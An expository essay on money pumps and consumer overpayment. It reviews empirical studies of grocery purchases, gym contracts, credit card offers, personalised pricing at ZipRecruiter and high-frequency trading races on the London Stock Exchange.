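In month 1 the household paid extra for the tea basket, so it seems to prefer that basket, but in month 2 it paid extra for the coffee basket. No fixed ranking of the two baskets fits both purchases.

An exploiter who starts with a tea basket could sell it to the household for $5 in month 1 and buy a coffee basket from the shop for $4. In month 2 he sells the coffee basket for $5 and buys a tea basket for $4. He then has the same stock as before and $2 more. If the household buys basket x at prices p and basket x′ at prices p′, his profit is

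p·(x − x′) + p′·(x′ − x),

where p·x means the cost of basket x at prices p. The money pump index is this profit divided by what the household spent. Here it is $2 out of $10, or 20%.

Echenique and colleagues call the exploiter a fictional character. The household in the example buys at the shop's prices, and nobody collects the $2. The index measures an overpayment, because the household would have spent only $8 on the same two baskets if it had bought each in the other month.

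They calculated the index for 494 households that shopped at four grocery stores in a large Midwestern city between June 1991 and June 1993. They divided the two years into 26 four-week periods and compared all 325 pairs of periods. For 395 households, the purchases in at least one pair of periods contradicted each other. Searching for cycles of three or four periods added only one more household.

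The contradictions were few and small. The median household had two contradictory pairs out of 325, and the index averaged about 6% of spending in the periods involved, or $12.80 on a typical month's food. At that rate, a household with two contradictory pairs covering four separate periods would have overpaid by about $51 in two years, roughly 1% of its food bill. The index was higher for older, poorer, less educated and smaller households.

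Even these contradictions may not be real. The calculation used shelf prices, but households sometimes paid less with coupons. When Echenique and colleagues allowed for pricing errors as large as the usual variation in coupon discounts, they could not rule out that every household was consistent. Their test is lenient by design, but they had to cut the assumed error to a fifth of its original size before the test rejected consistency in even 5% of the cases.

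A consistent purchase record isn't strong evidence of careful shopping. Echenique and colleagues simulated households that divided their real budgets among products at random, and only three or four in 494 made inconsistent choices. A random shopper can look consistent because a given sum buys less of whatever has become more expensive.

### Changed tastes and late reactions

Suppose the household wanted more tea in month 1 and more coffee in month 2. Buying the baskets in the opposite order would have saved it $2 but given it the wrong drinks in both months. The index would still be 20%, even though the household got what it wanted each month.

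Echenique and colleagues argue that unstable tastes would produce a large money pump index, so the small one they found suggests that tastes were stable. They checked this with ice cream, which people buy most in summer. If tastes changed with the seasons, comparing summer with winter should produce a higher index than comparing winter with spring. The summer-winter index was lower, at 1.52% compared with 2.16% for winter and spring.

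This test could miss a change in tastes. As Echenique and colleagues acknowledge, shops tend to lower the price of a food when demand for it peaks, and a household that buys more ice cream when it is cheap doesn't contradict itself, even if its tastes have also changed. The index also depends on how much prices move. Suppose coffee had cost $1.45 and tea $1.55 in month 1, these prices had been swapped in month 2, and the household had bought the same two baskets. Its tastes could have changed just as much as before, but the index would be about 2% instead of 20%. A small index is therefore weak evidence of stable tastes.

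Averaging over contradictions causes other problems. If a household eliminates its smaller contradictions, its average rises even though it has become more consistent. The average is also hard to calculate, because 26 periods allow about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles. Echenique and colleagues therefore considered only cycles of up to four periods. In a comment on *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues showed that the mean and median index are impractical to compute for large datasets.

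Lanier and colleagues instead calculate the most an exploiter could earn from a household's whole record. The exploiter must supply every basket the household bought, and chooses the period in which to buy each one to minimize the total cost. Matching baskets to periods in this way is an optimal transport problem, like supplying shops from warehouses at the lowest shipping cost, and a computer can solve it quickly.

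Lanier and colleagues proved that the exploiter's maximum profit equals the household's smallest possible overpayment. The overpayment is the amount the household could have saved while getting the same total utility. It depends on the utility function assumed, and the smallest possible overpayment is the minimum across all utility functions that add up over the periods.

The new measure can also be positive for reasons other than inconsistency. In another of their examples, someone buys one unit each of two goods when each costs $1 per unit, and two units of each when the price is $2. An exploiter loses $2 in the first period by selling the small basket for $2 and buying the large one for $4. In the second period he sells the large basket for $8 and buys the small one for $4, ending $2 ahead overall. But the second period might be a holiday, when people buy more festive food even though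 it costs more. If the exploiter may not lose money in any period, his maximum profit here is zero. With that restriction, the measure is positive only when the purchases contradict each other as the coffee and tea baskets did.

A household whose tastes never change can still overpay if it reacts late to prices. Lanier and colleagues model a buyer who shops according to the prices of k periods ago. Let S be the amount a buyer could save by timing purchases perfectly instead of ignoring prices, and let α, between 0 and 1, measure how strongly each period's prices depend on those of the period before. The late buyer wastes

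(1 − αᵏ)S.

If α is 0.9, a buyer one period behind wastes 10% of S, and one ten periods behind wastes about 65%. So the same figure could come from contradictory preferences, a change of taste or slowness to notice prices, and receipts alone may not show which.

### Gym members who pay for visits they don't make

Contracts can provide better evidence than receipts because they let researchers compare what customers expected with what they did. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) tested for the forecasting mistake behind their earlier model of gym pricing. They followed 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England between 1997 and 2001. At two of the clubs, a monthly contract normally cost $70 to $85 and renewed itself until the member cancelled, while a ten-visit pass cost $100.

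Members with monthly contracts costing more than $70 went an average of 4.3 times a month. They paid over $17 per visit when they could have paid $10, and 80% of them would have spent less by paying per visit. Over their whole membership, they paid an average of about $1,400 and could have saved about $600.

Health club users predicted that they would go 9.5 times a month. At that rate, their average monthly fee of about $79 would have come to roughly $8 a visit, so the contract would have been a good deal.

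Members were also slow to cancel. On average, 2.3 full months passed between a member's last visit and the end of the contract, although members could cancel in person at the club or by written note. People on monthly contracts were 17% more likely to stay beyond a year than people who had signed up for a year, even though they were paying extra for the option to cancel any month.

DellaVigna and Malmendier compared these findings with several possible explanations.

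| Explanation | High cost per visit | Too many visits predicted | Late cancellation | Monthly members stay longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members dislike paying per visit | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Membership has other benefits | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Members know their weakness and want a commitment | Yes | No | No | No |
| Members forget to cancel | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sales staff put pressure on them | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
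| Members overestimate their future self-control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Members overestimate their future efficiency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last two explanations fit best, but the data can't separate them. Someone who expects more willpower next month makes the same mistake about attendance as someone who expects to get through work faster. Only the first person has the changing preferences that Laibson gave Naif.

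Most of the $600 is an overpayment, since members could have bought the same visits for less. The fees for the months after the last visit come closer to a money pump. At the average fee, a member paid about $180 for 2.3 months in which she never went, and she could have kept that money by cancelling sooner. However, she lost it by failing to act, not by accepting a series of trades, and her losses stopped when she cancelled.

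### Credit card offers with delayed charges

Ru and Schoar (2020), in *Do Credit Card Companies Screen for Behavioral Biases?*, analysed more than 1.3 million credit card offers sent to American households between 1999 and 2016 to study how lenders choose whom to tempt. They used software to record where the terms appeared in each letter, how large the type was and how complicated the language was.

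More than 90% of the letters mentioned late fees, penalty interest rates or fees for exceeding the credit limit only on the back pages, usually in small type. Low introductory interest rates almost always appeared on the front page in large type.

Lenders sent less educated households credit card offers with more delayed charges, and hid those charges more thoroughly in the letters. Holding income, credit score, age and several other traits constant, Ru and Schoar found that people with graduate degrees were offered late fees 2% lower and over-limit fees 4% lower than people who had not finished high school. Their offers were also 11% less likely to include a low introductory rate, and their annual fees, which customers can see from the start, were 11.7% higher. In an earlier version of the paper, Ru and Schoar reported that cards offering air miles, which lenders sent mainly to the most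 educated customers, relied much less on delayed charges.

A lender would have no reason to hide a card's delayed charges if it were trying to attract people who reasonably wanted to pay later because they were short of cash. Ru and Schoar also found that, at the same level of education, people with higher credit scores were offered cards with more delayed charges, and wealthier people were offered cards with higher late fees. The opposite would be more likely if lenders were serving people with little cash. Less educated households also received more offers that were worse in every respect than another offer from the same bank at the same time.

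This is good evidence that lenders target customers who are likely to overpay, but it doesn't show how much those customers lose, because the letters show what lenders offered, not who accepted or what they later paid. Some of the differences are also small, since 2% of a $35 late fee is 70 cents.

### Prices set from customer data

A seller with good data on a customer can raise the price without exploiting any mistake. Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, studied this at ZipRecruiter, an online recruitment company that sells to businesses. ZipRecruiter was charging small firms $99 a month. In August and September 2015, it quoted each of 7,867 new firms one of ten prices between $19 and $399, chosen at random.

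Before seeing a price, each firm had described itself and the job it wanted to fill. Dubé and Misra used these answers to estimate how sensitive each firm was to price. They then predicted what the company would earn under different pricing policies.

| Policy | Monthly price | Share of firms that buy | Revenue per firm quoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original price | $99 | 25% | $25.09 |
| Best single price | $327 | 12% | $39.01 |
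| Personalised prices | $126 to $6,292 | 12% | $46.57 |
| Personalised prices, capped | $126 to $499 | 13% | $42.21 |

Personalised prices raised predicted revenue by 19% over the best single price, or by 8% with a cap of $499, the highest price the company's managers were likely to consider. A second experiment, with new customers, confirmed that profits rose. But the company could gain much more, 55%, by moving from $99 to the best single price, which required information about customers as a group, not about any particular firm.

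Over 60% of firms did better with personalised prices than with a single price of $327, because their price was lower. The median personalised price was $277. Customers as a whole did worse, because the firms that valued the service most faced much higher prices. The firms that gained tended to be smaller, with around 10 employees compared with 20 for those that lost. These gains depend on using $327 as the baseline, since every personalised price was above the original $99.

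Dubé and Misra simulated sellers who could use only some of the firms' answers. In several cases, customers as a whole did even worse than when the seller used all the answers. Every version left customers worse off in total than the best single price did.

Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* describes a similar pattern in a simulation of ride-hailing. Personalised prices raised the platform's profits by about 8% and lowered riders' total gains by 2% to 3%, but left 62.5% of riders better off. The losers were riders willing to pay more for a shorter wait. When the platform based prices only on how much riders minded waiting, its profits rose by about 1% and riders' total gains didn't change.

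These studies measure what happens to an information rent when a seller learns more about its customers. Some of the gains from trade move from customers to the seller, and some move between customers. This is not a money pump, because customers can still refuse to buy. The seller's advantage might also shrink if customers knew how it set prices. ZipRecruiter's customers had a reason to describe themselves accurately, since the company used their answers to find suitable applicants, but a firm that knew its answers could triple the price would also have a reason to lie.

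### Races to trade at out-of-date prices

Traders can profit from speed even when nobody's preferences are secret or changing. A trading firm that quotes a price on a stock exchange makes a standing offer to buy or sell. Suppose it offers to sell a share for £10.00, and a jump in a related price in Chicago makes the share worth £10.01. The firm tries to cancel its offer while other traders try to accept it. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so one message is handled first even if everyone reacts at the same moment. If that message is another trader's acceptance, the trader buys the share for a penny less than it is worth.

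Ordinary market records show only the winner of a high-frequency trading race. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, obtained the London Stock Exchange's complete message records, which include failed attempts to trade or cancel. The sample contained 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in autumn 2015, according to the NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

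The hundred largest shares averaged 537 races a day each, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. An average race was worth about £2, so the races in one share were worth roughly £1,100 a day. In about a fifth of races, the winner had lost money one second later. Races made up 22% of all trading in these shares.

Aquilina and colleagues found that six firms won 82% of the races. In these races, the six did about 80% of the trading against standing offers but had made only about 42% of the offers that traders accepted, so on balance they profited from other traders' slowness.

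Ordinary investors pay for these races too, because firms that expect to lose some of them protect themselves by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that the races cost about 0.005% of the value traded, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. About $5 billion a year was at stake across the world's stock markets. They estimated that investors' trading costs would fall by 17% if exchanges prevented the races by collecting orders for a short interval and processing them together.

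The firm that loses £2 has the same preferences before and after the news. It loses because its price quote is out of date and its cancellation arrives too late. It would refuse the trade if it could, so the race is not a money pump. The winner doesn't need private information either, because all the racers can see the same news.

Faster trading mainly determines who profits from an out-of-date quote. As with the man with the dinner vouchers, it doesn't create more chances to profit, because a quote goes out of date only when the market moves, and a trader can accept it only once.

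### Why repeated pumping is hard to find

People may be too consistent for anyone to pump them repeatedly. The grocery data fit this explanation but are a poor test of it, since shoppers choosing at random would also look consistent, and pricing errors could explain the contradictions. The data also can't show whether exploiters would drive inconsistent people out of the market, because no seller in the data was trying to exploit anyone. Echenique and colleagues take no position on that question.

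Competition and ordinary shop practice may also protect people from money pumps. A supermarket charges every shopper the same shelf price and doesn't offer to exchange last month's coffee for tea at a fee. Both practices make it hard to run a circle of trades. But none of these studies compares similar customers in markets with more and fewer sellers, so they can't show how much of the protection comes from competition.

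Learning is easier to test because researchers can follow the same customers over time. Ru and Schoar cite a study by Sumit Agarwal and others, who examined more than four million credit card transactions. Customers paid an average of about $14 a month in late fees and other penalties, but these payments fell by about 75% over four years. Customers who learn at that rate would eventually escape many pumps, though a lender could collect a lot of money first.

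An exploiter may also hold back because a ruined customer can't pay. Ru and Schoar tested this by examining lenders' offers when American states increased unemployment benefits, which made people who lost their jobs less likely to default. Because states raised benefits at different times, Ru and Schoar could compare offers in states that had just done so with offers elsewhere, which makes this the most direct evidence in these studies of what restrains a seller. After an increase, the share of offers with low introductory rates rose by 18.9%, late fees rose by 2.7%, and lenders moved more of the unattractive terms to the back pages. The changes were largest for less educated households.

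Sellers also have easier ways to make money. A gym could collect about $600 more than a member needed to pay through a single contract with a monthly fee, without any further persuasion. The hypothetical exploiter of a grocery shopper would have earned about $51 in two years, and would have needed to store the goods and know in advance what the household would buy.

Some pumping could occur without researchers noticing. To identify it, they would need to see the same person both buy and sell, and to know what that person wanted each time. Grocery receipts show only purchases. Stock exchange records show trades in both directions, but a trader who buys a share in the morning and sells it for less in the afternoon may have received new information in between.
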